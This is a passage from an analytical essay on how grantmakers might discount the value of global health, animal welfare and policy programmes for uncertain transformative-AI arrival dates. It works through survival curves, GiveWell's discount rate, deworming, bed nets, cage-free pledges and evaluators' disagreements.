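With ordinary interest rates, the decline is slow. *Declining discount rates* (Gollier, Koundouri and Pantelidis, 2008) used long-term interest rates in nine countries to estimate a rate that starts at 4.2% and falls to 2.3% after 100 years and 1.8% after 200. Using an example from that paper in which the true rate is either 3% or 5%, Joshi suggested lowering GiveWell's 4% rate by only 0.1 percentage points, because GiveWell's benefits arrive within a few decades. With AI, the certainty-equivalent hazard in the table falls by eight percentage points in the first ten years, because the two advisers' hazards differ by a factor of ten.

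A grantmaker may also have a continuous range of hazards in mind instead of two. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out a result by the researcher Peter Sozou for this case. Suppose the probability density of each hazard h is (1/k) × e^(−h/k), where k is the average hazard. Weighting each survival curve by that density gives

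∫ (1/k) × e^(−h/k) × e^(−ht) dh = 1 / (1 + kt), with the integral running from zero to infinity.

This is the slowly falling curve that *Why wait?* uses. It needs only one number, but it gives a lot of weight to slow timelines. With k at 10% a year, there is almost a one-in-ten chance that the hazard is below 1%, which would put the median arrival date at least 69 years away. A grantmaker who thinks that is too much weight should use a few explicit curves instead.

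### Relying on small probabilities

If the long-timeline case can dominate the result even at low credence, a grantmaker may worry about funding programmes because of a remote possibility. Tarsney faces an extreme version of this problem. He thinks that a full probability distribution for r, the rate of nullifying events, would be mostly guesswork, and that the answer would depend heavily on its tails. So he sets minimum credences that he thinks any reasonable person should accept, including a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilization will eventually settle other star systems and a one-in-a-thousand chance that, if it does, r will be no more than one in a million a year. With his other cautious assumptions, these two credences are enough to make research on pandemic risks worth at least 47 times as much as the public health work.

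Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. As a rough test, he suggests removing the best and worst outcomes from each option and checking how much probability has to be removed before the choice changes.

Most ordinary grants would pass that test. M cannot exceed 1, so a curve with a credence of one in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to M. The delayed programme, by contrast, depends on a curve with 50% credence. The worry becomes serious again only if the undiscounted benefits are enormous, as they might be if an evaluator expects a constitutional reform to produce centuries of good government.

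### The dispute over GiveWell's rate

The writer of *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued in a companion essay that GiveWell should replace its single 4% discount rate with a probability distribution. The choice matters most for deworming, because GiveWell's model has the extra earnings start after eight years and last for 40. With a discount rate of d a year, their value is proportional to

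x⁸ × (1 − x⁴⁰) / (1 − x), where x = 1 / (1 + d)

Lowering d from 4% to 2% raises this value by 58%, while raising d to 6% lowers it by 33%. If 2% and 6% are equally likely, the expected value is 12% higher than at a flat 4%. The writer offered this distribution only as an illustration, but thought GiveWell was clearly wrong to be certain of 4%.

Readers mostly accepted the mathematics. One suggested letting the distribution vary by country, since growth forecasts do, but the writer thought a single distribution would capture most of the gain. The main objection was that GiveWell has limited staff time to improve its models, and a more complicated model gives people more chances to make mistakes.

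That objection is reasonable when the gain is 12%. It is much weaker for AI timelines, because averaging the hazards first would cut the delayed programme's M from 0.33 to 0.10, and avoiding that error takes only a few more spreadsheet columns.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* raises the discount rate from 4% to 7% to allow for AI, which cuts the value of deworming by about 45%. If the true addition for AI is instead equally likely to be zero or six percentage points, the average rate is still 7%, but the expected loss is only 33%.

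### Inputs that move together

So far, the two curves have differed only in when AI arrives. The date may also be linked to what AI does when it arrives, and averaging each input separately would lose that link.

In the companion essay's example, a coin has a 50% chance of being fair, a 25% chance of having two heads and a 25% chance of having two tails. Each toss has a 50% chance of coming up heads, but the chance of three heads in a row is five in 16 rather than one in eight, because if the first toss comes up heads, the coin is more likely to have two heads.

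The links between AI inputs could be strong:

- **Early arrival and catastrophe.** Someone who replied to Forethought's essay argued that short timelines are riskier, and that most people working on AI should therefore focus on them. The advice doesn't carry over to a school programme, which has no influence over AI. But if early arrival does make catastrophe more likely, q should be higher under the short curve.
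- **Early arrival and the lag.** AI that arrives early because it rapidly improved itself might also spread quickly. The writer of *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* accepted that a slower take-off would mean a longer wait before the poorest countries felt the effects. The link could also run the other way, because by 2050 more villages will have the electricity and phones that AI services need.
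- **The date and the size of the benefit.** If AI is close, ordinary automation may already be reducing the wages that a programme is meant to raise.

To see how much this matters, suppose q is 90% under the three-year curve and 50% under the 30-year curve, with no lag. Computing M for the delayed programme under each curve and then averaging gives 0.47. Using the average q of 70% for both gives 0.53. The difference comes from the last term of

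E[S(t)] = 1 − E[q] × E[F(t)] − Cov(q, F(t))

The covariance, Cov(q, F(t)), is positive when q is higher in worlds where AI arrives sooner. In that case, leaving it out makes the programme look safer than it is.

A grantmaker might already have included this effect without knowing it. Anyone asked how likely AI is to end the benefit *if it arrives within 20 years* should give more weight to the short-timeline world, because most of those arrivals happen there. In this example, the correct answer is 79%, and using it for both curves again gives an M of 0.47. Asking for q separately under each curve avoids the ambiguity.

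If the benefits also differ between curves, the grantmaker should divide the average surviving value by the average original value instead of averaging the values of M. Suppose the delayed programme is worth one unit a year under the short curve and 1.5 under the long one, and q is 1 again. About 0.4 of 20 units survive under the short curve and 19.1 of 30 under the long one. The average surviving value is 9.7 units and the average original value is 25, so M is 0.39. Averaging the two values of M would give 0.33.

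With more than two or three links, a simulation is easier than a formula:

1. Pick an arrival curve at random, in proportion to credence.
2. Draw an arrival date from that curve, allowing for the possibility that AI never arrives.
3. Decide what AI does to the benefit, using probabilities that suit that curve and date. Do this once per run, because AI arrives only once.
4. If AI ends the benefit, draw a lag that suits the same story. A catastrophe and a slow boom should have different lags.
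5. Draw the size of the benefit and the date when something other than AI would end it. Add up the benefit until it ends, then add it up again for the same run as if AI never arrived.
6. After 10,000 runs, divide the total with AI by the total without it. The result is M.

If the original benefit is the same in every run, the standard error after 10,000 runs is at most 0.005, far smaller than the uncertainty about the inputs. Recording which curve each run used helps the grantmaker see where the surviving value comes from.

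### When no single credence is defensible

If two trustees cannot agree on how much credence each curve deserves, the evaluator can report M for a range of curves without weighting them. Tarsney does something similar with r. He reports results for many values and identifies the one at which the choice changes, about 0.0135% a year in his model with space settlement.

| Median arrival time, constant hazard | M if benefits start now | M if benefits start in year 10 |
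|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 5 years | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 10 years | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 20 years | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 30 years | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 50 years | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The next step is to find the value of M at which the decision changes. Suppose that, before any allowance for AI, the delayed programme does 2.5 times as much good per dollar as a fast alternative that loses almost nothing to AI. The delayed programme is the better choice if M is above 1/2.5, or 0.40. With a constant hazard, that requires a median arrival time of about 14.5 years or more.

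The evaluator can also express the flip point as a credence. If the three-year and 30-year curves are the only candidates, the necessary credence in the 30-year curve is

p = (1/k − 0.02) / (0.64 − 0.02)

where k is the programme's advantage before allowing for AI.

| Advantage over the fast alternative, k | M needed | Credence needed in the 30-year curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | Impossible, even at 100% |
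| 2 times | 0.50 | 78% |
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 62% |
| 5 times | 0.20 | 29% |
| 20 times | 0.05 | 5% |

The trustees may not need to agree. If one has 40% credence in the 30-year curve and the other has 70%, both should fund a programme with a fivefold advantage and reject one with a 1.5-fold advantage. They disagree only about programmes in between, such as the one with a 2.5-fold advantage.

Reporting a range doesn't justify picking whichever curve one prefers. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The trustees also can't count on the disagreement resolving itself, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events happen.

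Some evidence could still narrow the range, especially on questions where the two advisers' predictions differ, such as whether AI will be doing most office work by the end of 2028. An observation that is twice as likely under the 30-year curve as under the three-year one would raise a 50% credence in the 30-year curve to 67%, enough to justify funding the programme with an advantage of 2.5. Three years without transformative AI would raise the same 50% to 65%. *Enough about AI timelines* warns that if new forecasts keep changing someone's plans, the plans may depend too heavily on timeline assumptions.

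For the delayed programme, evidence about the slow forecast matters far more than evidence about the fast one. Cutting the fast forecast's median from three years to two lowers the average M only from 0.33 to 0.32, while cutting the slow forecast's median from 30 years to 20 lowers it to 0.27.

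## Applying the method to global health

GiveWell publishes the models behind its recommendations, so anyone can apply a survival curve to its figures. They first need to know how much of GiveWell's 4% discount rate, if any, already accounts for AI.

### What GiveWell's 4% covers

GiveWell (2020) built the rate from three parts, in an internal note that it calls rough:

- **Rising incomes, 1.7%.** GiveWell expected consumption to grow by 3% a year, which makes later income gains worth a little less.
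- **Compounding benefits, 0.9%.** Money that arrives early can reduce stress and improve nutrition, and those gains lead to others.
- **Temporal uncertainty, 1.4%.** This is the yearly chance that something unforeseen stops the expected benefits from arriving. GiveWell's examples are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability.

GiveWell set pure time preference at zero. Its discount rate mostly affects the value of the extra income that children earn as adults because a programme made them healthier, and to a lesser extent the value of the long-run benefits of cash transfers.

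Temporal uncertainty is the hazard rate of events that would nullify an intervention's effects. The 1.4% was the judgement of one researcher, James Snowden. A second researcher, Caitlin McGugan, preferred a total rate of 6% but thought 4% was reasonable. In 2018, according to Joshi, GiveWell's figure for temporal uncertainty was about 0.5%, which the document justified by an "intuitive feeling" about how often the world might change enough to nullify the effects of deworming, for example through "radically different labor markets".

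If the whole 1.4% were for AI, it would imply a 50% chance of arrival within about 50 years, or by around 2070. Some of the 1.4% must be for wars and other disasters, so the AI date it implies is even later. The most cautious 2026 forecast described earlier, from the expert panel, reaches 50% in about 2057.

GiveWell still discounts for "intertemporal uncertainty", which includes fundamental changes that would make a programme ineffective, but its July 2025 blog post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives no figure for this. Reviewers writing in January 2026 still treated 4% as GiveWell's current discount rate. Donors who disagree can copy GiveWell's cost-effectiveness workbook and enter their own rate.

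### What the reviewers made of the 1.4%

GiveWell paid Rethink Priorities to review the rate in 2023. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Kudymowa and Hu recommended raising the total to 4.3%, mainly because they expected incomes to grow faster. They spent little time on the 1.4% and kept it, with low confidence, because it was roughly in line with other organisations' estimates of 0.1–2.3%.

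That agreement is weak support for the figure, because most of those estimates measure something narrower. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used 0.225% a year for benefits more than 25 years away, based on Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of human extinction. Joshi's 2.3%, the top of the range, includes only 0.1 percentage points for AI, also for extinction. Neither figure accounts for an AI boom that everyone survives but that makes the extra earnings irrelevant.

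The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the review in January 2026. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators agreed with zero time preference but disagreed about how to discount health and how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. *Evaluation 1 (brief)* (2026) supports the move to 4.3% but notes "enormous uncertainty" about the inputs. *Evaluation 2* (2026) considers both rates reasonable and the difference not worth worrying about, since the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least as much. It also criticises the review for going into great detail about an imprecise exercise while overlooking more important questions.

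AI timelines could affect the estimated value of deworming much more than a small change in the discount rate. Raising the rate from 4% to 4.3% lowers the value of the extra earnings by about 6%. Allowing for transformative AI, with a median forecast of ten years until it arrives, lowers it by 73% if AI ends the benefit on arrival.

The disagreement about extra income also affects q. GiveWell measures income gains in percentages instead of dollars, and Kuruc and colleagues note that a 4% discount on percentage gains is equivalent to more than 7% on dollar gains. In most of its model, GiveWell treats a 10% raise as equally valuable to rich and poor people, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1 in the wealth effect, but it used 1.59 to calculate the 1.7%. Kudymowa and Hu recommended using one number throughout, and calculated that choosing 1 would cut the total discount rate from 4% to 2.3%.

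In the earlier example of a boom that raises wages fourteenfold, a 10% raise would keep all of its value with a multiplier of 1 but only about a fifth with a multiplier of 1.59. How high q should be for such a boom therefore depends partly on the multiplier.

### The argument for shorter timelines

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued in October 2022 that GiveWell's allowance for AI was incompatible with what many AI safety researchers believed. The essay's annual discount of 3.8% for AI came from Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of 2040, while the AI Impacts survey's median of 2059 gave 1.9%.

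With an allowance for other upheavals, these became total discount rates of 7% and 5%. The 7% rate cut the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 45–46%, and the 5% rate cut it by 19%. The writer had no new views on when AI would arrive, but worried that GiveWell was unintentionally disagreeing with the specialists, and asked GiveWell to say so and explain why if it expected AI to take longer.

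For comparison, a ten-year median combined with GiveWell's 4% is equivalent to a total rate of 11.5%.

In the comments, one reader objected that the essay ignored the transfer lag, and another thought the lag would change the total discount by only a few percent. The first reader also argued that AI could make saving a life more valuable, because the person might live longer or better.

Joshi had tested several programmes by changing the discount rate in a copy of GiveWell's 2022 model.

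| Programme | Change at 5% | Change at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming, four charities | −17% to −19% | −64% to −68% |
| Bed nets | −4.8% | −14.3% |
| Cash transfers | −2.3% | −11.2% |
| Vitamin A supplements | −0.1% | +3.4% |

The cash row shows the change in the value of cash itself, while the deworming and vitamin A rows show changes relative to cash. Vitamin A appears to gain at 10% because its own value falls by about 8%, less than the 11% fall for cash. Because of a quirk in the model, the bed-net figures leave out GiveWell's adjustment for how a grant affects other funders' spending.

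Deworming's estimated value falls the most because nearly all of it is income that people earn many years later. Bed nets and vitamin A mainly save children's lives, a benefit that GiveWell's 2020 note does not discount.

### Deworming

Deworming programs are no longer among GiveWell's top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell removed them in 2022 because it was uncertain about their impact, though it still estimated them to be highly cost-effective. GiveWell has continued to fund deworming, including through a 2024 renewal grant for Deworm the World that covers Nigeria, Pakistan, Kenya and India.

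Take GiveWell's 40 years of extra earnings, starting in year 8, and assume that AI has a constant hazard with a median of m years and always ends them as soon as it arrives. The persistence multiplier is then

M = Σ (s/1.04)^t / Σ (1/1.04)^t, where s = 2^(−1/m)

Both sums run from year 8 to year 47. With a ten-year median, s is 0.933, the top sum is 4.03 and the bottom sum is 15.04, so M is 0.27.

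This calculation keeps the full 4% discount rate. If all of the 1.4% was meant to account for AI, the sum in the numerator should use 1.026 instead of 1.04 to avoid counting AI twice, which raises the sum to 5.05. Dividing by the same 15.04 gives a multiplier of 0.34 for GiveWell's published value. The table shows both versions for three medians.

| Median arrival time | Equivalent total discount rate | Share of published value left, none of the 1.4% for AI | Share left, all of the 1.4% for AI |
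|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 31% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10 years | 11.5% | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 30 years | 6.4% | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The overlap matters most for forecasts that put transformative AI further away, because the hazard is then small and 1.4% is a large fraction of it. Joshi's tally of wars, pandemics and other non-AI risks comes to 2.2% a year, so keeping the whole 1.4% for those risks is easier to defend than removing it. If half of the 1.4% was for AI, the ten-year figure is 0.30.

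Equal credence in the three-year and 30-year medians gives an M of 0.32.

The eight-year wait before the earnings start causes much of the reduction in estimated value. If the median forecast for transformative AI is ten years away, there is only a 57% chance that it will not have arrived by the time the earnings start.

How long the earnings gains last is also uncertain. GiveWell relies mainly on a trial in Kenya that measured incomes about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and it has considered whether the gains fade. If they fade by 5% a year, M rises to 0.35, because a larger share of the value comes early. But the deworming programme is then worth about 45% less before any allowance for AI.

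Each year of lag, up to eight, raises M by about 7%. A two-year lag raises M from 0.27 to 0.31, and a ten-year lag raises it to 0.52. The commenter who expected the lag to make little difference was therefore right only if the lag is very short.

The assumption that AI always ends the benefit matters even more. With the q of 49% from the earlier deworming example and no lag, M is 0.64. A ten-year lag raises M to 0.77.

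### Saving a life

A bed net that prevents a child's death in 2028 gives the child perhaps 60 more years of life. If AI cures malaria in 2035, the child still needed the net to survive until then, so AI can eliminate the value of the remaining years only by killing the child or making those years not worth living.

Greaves made the general point about health programmes, without reference to AI, in *Discounting future health*. Uncertainty is a good reason to discount a future benefit if the programme might fail or if better medicine might make it unnecessary. But nobody expects what Greaves calls a "cure for deadness", so analysts should discount a saved life for these uncertainties only up to the date when the person would otherwise have died. After that date, they should discount it only for the risk of human extinction.

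AI could make the nets unnecessary if it defeated malaria after the donation but before the deaths the nets would have prevented. Donations usually take effect within a couple of years, so AI would have to arrive almost immediately and reach poor villages without delay.

For the remaining years, suppose AI has a ten-year median and a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrives. Without any other discounting,

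M = 1 − 0.10 × (average of F(t) over 60 years) = 1 − 0.10 × 0.76 = 0.92

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the forecast date hardly affects M, which is 0.91 with a three-year median and 0.95 with a 30-year median. The 90% chance of no catastrophe keeps M from falling below 0.90. A donor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% gets an M of 0.62 with a ten-year median.

Joshi suggested a similar adjustment in 2022, after noticing that GiveWell accounted for the risk of civilisational collapse when valuing deworming but not when valuing saving lives. He proposed estimating how many years each age group could expect to live and applying the risk to those years. He suspected this would make little difference. At a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, his own figure for AI, the adjustment would lower the value of 60 years of life by only 3%.

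It isn't clear how GiveWell discounts health. Its 2020 note leaves deaths undiscounted, but Kudymowa and Hu describe GiveWell as discounting health benefits by the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty. Joshi found a rate of 0.5% for future averted deaths in GiveWell's model of New Incentives, a charity that encourages childhood vaccination. Discounting each of the child's 60 years at 1.4% would remove 32% of their value, compared with the 8% lost from a one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe. On Greaves's argument, applying the full 1.4% to those years would be a mistake, because most of it covers events that leave the child alive.

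### Whether AI makes a saved life worth more

In the method as described so far, AI can only reduce the value of saving a life. But if AI cures diseases and makes people rich, a child saved in 2028 might live much longer and better than GiveWell assumes. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* accepts this in its author's comments, and suggests there that even a small chance of ending death by ageing could put the life expectancy of someone alive today above 100.

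In a simple model of how strong the effect could be, a donor can either save a five-year-old from malaria or give money to ten adults. People normally live for 80 years, with one unit of welfare a year. If superintelligence arrives in 50 years, those still alive live for 1,000 years and have 1,000 units a year from then on. The model measures each person's life by the logarithm of its total welfare, so doubling a small total counts as much as doubling a large one.

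Without superintelligence, saving the child raises lifetime welfare from 5 units to 80, which increases its natural logarithm by 2.77. With superintelligence, the child's lifetime welfare reaches 950,050 units and the logarithm increases by 12.15. The cash doubles each adult's ordinary welfare, which increases the logarithm by 0.69 per person without superintelligence but by almost nothing with it, because 50 extra units are tiny compared with 950,050.

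| Chance of superintelligence in 50 years | Saving the child | Cash for ten adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.77 | 6.93 |
| 50% | 7.46 | 3.47 |
| 100% | 12.15 | 0.0005 |

Cash is better if the chance of superintelligence is below about 25%, and saving the child is better above that.

The numbers are invented, and the assumed effect of cash is very generous. Each family receives only one year's salary, but the model assumes that this doubles the recipients' welfare for the rest of their ordinary lives. A smaller effect would lower the 25%. The logarithm also greatly reduces the estimated value of cash. If the model added up welfare instead, the 500 extra units the ten adults received before superintelligence arrived would count in full, though saving the child would still be worth far more.

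Several objections apply even if the numbers are right:

**Catastrophe.** Superintelligence might kill everyone, in which case the child loses decades of life. The average lifespan could still rise while the typical lifespan falls, if a few possible futures contain extremely long lives. A donor who cares about the average will then reach a different answer from one who is reluctant to rely on unlikely, enormous gains.

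**Replacement.** A very rich society could create as many happy people as it wanted, so if only total happiness matters, saving a child before such a society exists may add little. If the society devotes a fixed amount of resources to human welfare, the child's long life could even come at other people's expense. The usual answer is that a living child has a claim that a possible future person doesn't. Most people would think it wrong to kill a thousand infants even if their parents later had a thousand more. A donor who is unsure can give some weight to both views.

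A child whose life is saved will benefit from the new medicine and wealth only if they reach that child. The same condition decides whether an AI boom makes deworming unnecessary. A grantmaker who assumes that the proceeds of AI will reach poor families when valuing the saved life therefore has to assume the same when valuing the extra earnings from deworming.

The possible gain therefore belongs on a separate line with an explicit probability, like the other benefits that begin when AI arrives. Take the earlier 30% chance of a boom that reaches poor people, and suppose that each year of the child's life after arrival is then worth twice as much. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a ten-year median,

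M = 1 − (0.10 × 0.76) + (0.30 × 0.76) = 1.15

M can exceed 1 here because AI adds a benefit that the original estimate left out. If those years were worth ten times as much, M would be about 3.0. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between two and ten, so a grantmaker should report the result with and without this line.

### How the ranking shifts

Bed nets and vitamin A supplements save lives and also raise the later earnings of children who would have survived anyway. Joshi's figures are consistent with the added earnings making up about a third of the value of bed nets and an eighth of the value of vitamin A, but these shares are rough, and a grantmaker should use GiveWell's own breakdown instead.

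The next table uses a ten-year median and no lag. It multiplies the value of saved lives by 0.92 and treats later earnings like those from deworming. This slightly overstates the value of bed nets and vitamin A, because the children they help are often younger than those who are dewormed and start work later. Extending Joshi's result for cash from a 10% discount rate to 11.5% gives an M of about 0.87.

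| Programme | AI always ends later earnings | AI ends later earnings 49% of the time | Same 49%, and a shared boom doubles the value of saved years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cash transfers | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bed nets | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Vitamin A | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Discounting reduces the value of deworming more than that of any other intervention in the table. If deworming and bed nets were equally valuable before discounting, deworming would be worth 38% as much as bed nets in the first column and 77% as much in the second.

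Deworming would probably still be more cost-effective than cash after the discount. Joshi reports that in GiveWell's 2022 model, the deworming charity SCI was 13.5 times as cost-effective as cash. Multiplying by 0.27/0.87 reduces that to about four times, and using the second column's figures reduces it to about nine times.

Cash keeps more of its value than bed nets in the first two columns, but the difference is far too small to make cash better than malaria programmes. By GiveWell's very rough estimate in July 2025, $10,000 could double the consumption of around 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. GiveWell (2025) values a year of doubled consumption at 1 and the life of a child aged one to four at 127. The malaria programme therefore does about 17 times as much good, before counting the wider effects of either. With a 50% chance of catastrophe,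 bed nets would have an M of about 0.50. If they started with the same 17-fold advantage, they would still do about ten times as much good as cash.

Deworming's ranking depends about equally on when AI arrives and on whether it ends the extra earnings. Moving the median arrival from ten years to 30 raises deworming's M from 0.27 to 0.61, and lowering q from 100% to 49% raises it to 0.64. For bed nets and vitamin A, the arrival date matters much less than the chance of catastrophe and the value, if any, a donor places on longer and better lives after AI.

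## Applying the method to institutions and research

A bed net starts protecting a child within a year or two of the donation. A grant for a new law, a slower-growing breed of chicken or a vaccine may help nobody for ten years or more, because the law must first be passed, the chicken bred or the vaccine tested. If transformative AI makes the result irrelevant before then, the grant achieves nothing.

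As with the delayed programme earlier, the persistence multiplier, M, can't exceed the probability that the benefit survives until its start date. If AI's arrival has a constant hazard with a ten-year median and always ends the benefit, that limit is 0.76 for a law that takes effect in year 4 and 0.50 for one that takes effect in year 10.

### Reforms for farmed animals

Animal charities have tried this calculation more openly than most. Anima International, which campaigns for farmed animals in Poland, paid the researcher Saulius Šimčikas to estimate how much good its programmes do per dollar. One of them presses food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. To work out how many years of difference such a pledge makes, Šimčikas drew three curves:

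- The share of the company's hens that would be cage-free each year if it keeps its pledge. This falls slowly, because companies merge, go bankrupt or forget what they promised decades ago.
- The share that would be cage-free if nobody had campaigned professionally. This rises, mainly because the EU might ban cages.
- The probability that the pledge is still relevant. Catastrophe, cheap cultivated meat (grown from animal cells) or hens bred not to suffer could all make it irrelevant.

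Šimčikas subtracted the second curve from the first, multiplied the difference by the third and added up the results for all years, which gave 26. That difference serves as the benefit profile, b(t), and the third curve is a survival curve. The survival curve falls by 1.5% a year until 2049, by 2.5% a year from 2050 to 2150 and by 1% a year after that, so it reaches 50% in about 2062. Šimčikas relied partly on intuition and partly on a forecast that people will slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as they do now, but only 12% as many in 2122.

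Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, thought this curve fell too slowly and replaced its 37-year median with one of nine years. Both mostly work on AI, and Anima International had asked for advice on how AI should change animal advocacy. They called their own curve oversimplified, but felt fairly strongly that charities should apply some discount of this kind, even a flat 10% a year.

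Suppose a company makes a pledge at the end of 2026 with a deadline seven years later, and the pledge makes a difference for 30 years after the deadline. Discounting by Šimčikas's relevance curve leaves 70% of the pledge's value. Discounting by an AI forecast with a ten-year median leaves 26%, if AI always ends the benefit when it arrives. A grantmaker who wants to use both curves should first remove from Šimčikas's the part of the decline that AI would cause, such as the decline from an early switch to cultivated meat.

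The AI discount also narrows an old disagreement among evaluators. Šimčikas notes that they often assume five years of impact when 50 would be just as reasonable, and that choice changes the estimated value tenfold. If the benefit starts immediately, a ten-year median for the arrival of transformative AI reduces those figures to 4.2 and 14 years, a difference of a little over threefold.

### How long reforms take to reach animals

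Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* examines how soon common interventions could help an animal in the best case. American farmers slaughter beef cattle at 18–22 months, so people who stop eating beef today may not reduce the number of cattle until the animals already alive have gone to market. Chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, but they descend from several generations of breeding flocks, which take longer to shrink.

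Cage-free barns take months or years to build. Switching to slower-growing breeds could take years, because breeders have to raise great-grandparents, grandparents and parents first. New laws are slow to pass and often include a phase-in period. But a machine that stuns animals before slaughter can help them as soon as a plant installs it.

A reader with experience of corporate campaigns corrected some of these delays. Breeders have already built up stock of the slower-growing chickens, so expanding it now takes a year or two. A farmer can convert a barn quickly if the hens in it are near the end of their lives. Many companies start converting as soon as they make a pledge instead of waiting for the deadline.

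That last correction changes the result. If the company in the example converts its suppliers evenly over the seven years before the deadline, more hens benefit early, so M rises from 0.26 to 0.31 and the value that survives rises by a third. An evaluator should therefore enter the expected share of cage-free hens in each year, not just the deadline.

The table gives the probability that AI has not arrived when the benefit begins. The stunner's delay comes from Vasco Grilo, who assumed in a reply to Vaintrob and West that it would take a year to reach an agreement with a shrimp producer, then about seven months to deliver the machine and get it working. The estimate for corporate campaigns is the midpoint of the three to five years given by Harris (2025) in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*.

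| Intervention | Wait before animals benefit | AI not yet arrived, 10-year median | AI not yet arrived, 3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp stunner | 1.6 years | 90% | 69% |
| Lower demand for beef | 20 months | 89% | 68% |
| Typical corporate campaign | 4 years | 76% | 40% |
| Cage-free pledge met at a seven-year deadline | 7 years | 62% | 20% |

If the stunner works for ten years, its M is 0.65 with a ten-year median, against 0.26 for the pledge.

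Short timelines also make delaying tactics compare better with permanent victories. Suppose a factory farm takes five years to build and would then operate for 30. Without discounting for AI, protesters who delay it by five years prevent a sixth as many years of farming as protesters who block it for good. With a ten-year median, the delay prevents 3.0 expected years of farming before AI arrives and the permanent block prevents 8.9, so the delay is worth a third as much. Short timelines only reduce the value of the alternatives, as became clear in an exchange between Grilo and a reader of Hazo's essay who had at first seemed to suggest that they make the delay itself more valuable.

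Blocking a farm may only delay production until it starts elsewhere. Šimčikas guesses a 45% chance of a one-month delay, a 50% chance of a one-year delay and a 5% chance of ten fewer years of chicken farming. About half of the expected benefit comes from the ten-year outcome, and that is the only part that an AI forecast changes much.

### Whether a pledge would outlast AI

These figures assume that AI always ends the benefit, and Vaintrob and West defend a similar assumption. They recommend counting an intervention's effects after AI transforms the world as roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last and do good. Without claiming that every pledge would lapse, they argue that nobody can predict the effects in such a strange world, and that those effects could just as easily be harmful. For example, West thinks it would be a mistake to lock in a declaration that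 protects animals from genetic modification, because it could prevent farmers from breeding animals that feel less pain.

For the same reason, they reject the argument that even a tiny chance of improving a vast future justifies the money, because a tiny chance of making that future worse would count just as much against spending it.

Lewis Bollard, who has led Coefficient Giving's grantmaking for farmed animals, objected that this discount was too steep. He listed six ways the world might look in 2050 and asked whether a cage-free pledge by McDonald's would still matter in each.

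| World in 2050 | Does the pledge still matter? | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | Raises q |
| People eat cultivated meat or something stranger | No | Raises q |
| People eat similar food but not at McDonald's | No | Raises q |
| Society changes radically but McDonald's survives | Yes | Lowers q |
| AI matters about as much as the internet | Yes | Lowers the arrival curve |
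| Nobody builds AGI | Yes | Lowers the arrival curve |

Bollard thought the first three were not obviously more likely than the last three. But the list combines two questions, because transformative AI has not arrived in the last two worlds. If all six are equally likely, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is two-thirds, and q is 75%.

Michael Dickens was much less hopeful in his reply. He gave 65% to the first world (including a 50% chance that everyone dies), 15% to the second, 15% to the last and almost nothing to the others. That implies a q of at least 94%. For the example pledge, M is 0.44 if q is 75%, 0.30 if q is 94% and 0.26 if q is 100%.

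The dispute over q is mostly about the fourth world. Bollard saw no clear reason why McDonald's would drop its policy even if it fired all its staff. West answered that companies already treat a 40% rise in egg prices as sufficient excuse to abandon their pledges, and that an upheaval of the global order would give them a stronger one. He also expected that once restaurants could run without people, companies would soon find something more profitable than battery cages, possibly something crueller.

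Michael St Jules added that even a pledge that survives might make no difference if shoppers become rich enough to ignore the extra cost. But he disagreed with Dickens about how quickly McDonald's would disappear. Dickens compared the change AI would bring to the change since medieval times, when nobody could have imagined McDonald's. St Jules replied that ten years after AI arrives, most of the same people would still be alive and have the tastes they grew up with.

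Factory farms may well survive transformative AI. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives a 32% chance that AI ends them, assuming humans still exist. It argues that technology that makes cultivated meat cheap would also make ordinary meat cheaper, and that there is no evidence people would then prefer cultivated meat.

That 32% is too low to use as q for a pledge. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone and, if factory farms survive, a 50% chance that the pledge no longer affects how they treat hens. Then q is 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5), or 69%, and the pledge's M is 0.49.

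Counting post-transition effects as zero is more defensible than the simpler rule Vaintrob and West also suggest, which gives no value to anything more than ten years away. They call this simpler rule "viable but very simplistic". It would count only three of the pledge's 30 years, for an M of 0.10, even though there is a 50% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year 10.

Grilo expects full automation of remote work to take about 20 years and preferred a discount rate of 3% a year. A constant hazard rate with a 20-year median is about 3.5% a year, so 3% is low unless AI sometimes leaves an intervention's benefit intact or takes time to end it.

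### Laws, ministries and courts

A law can survive some changes that would end a company's pledge. A company that replaced McDonald's would not be bound by McDonald's pledges, but it would still have to obey the law. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* points out that if AI systems are designed to follow human laws, the content of those laws could matter as much as it does now.

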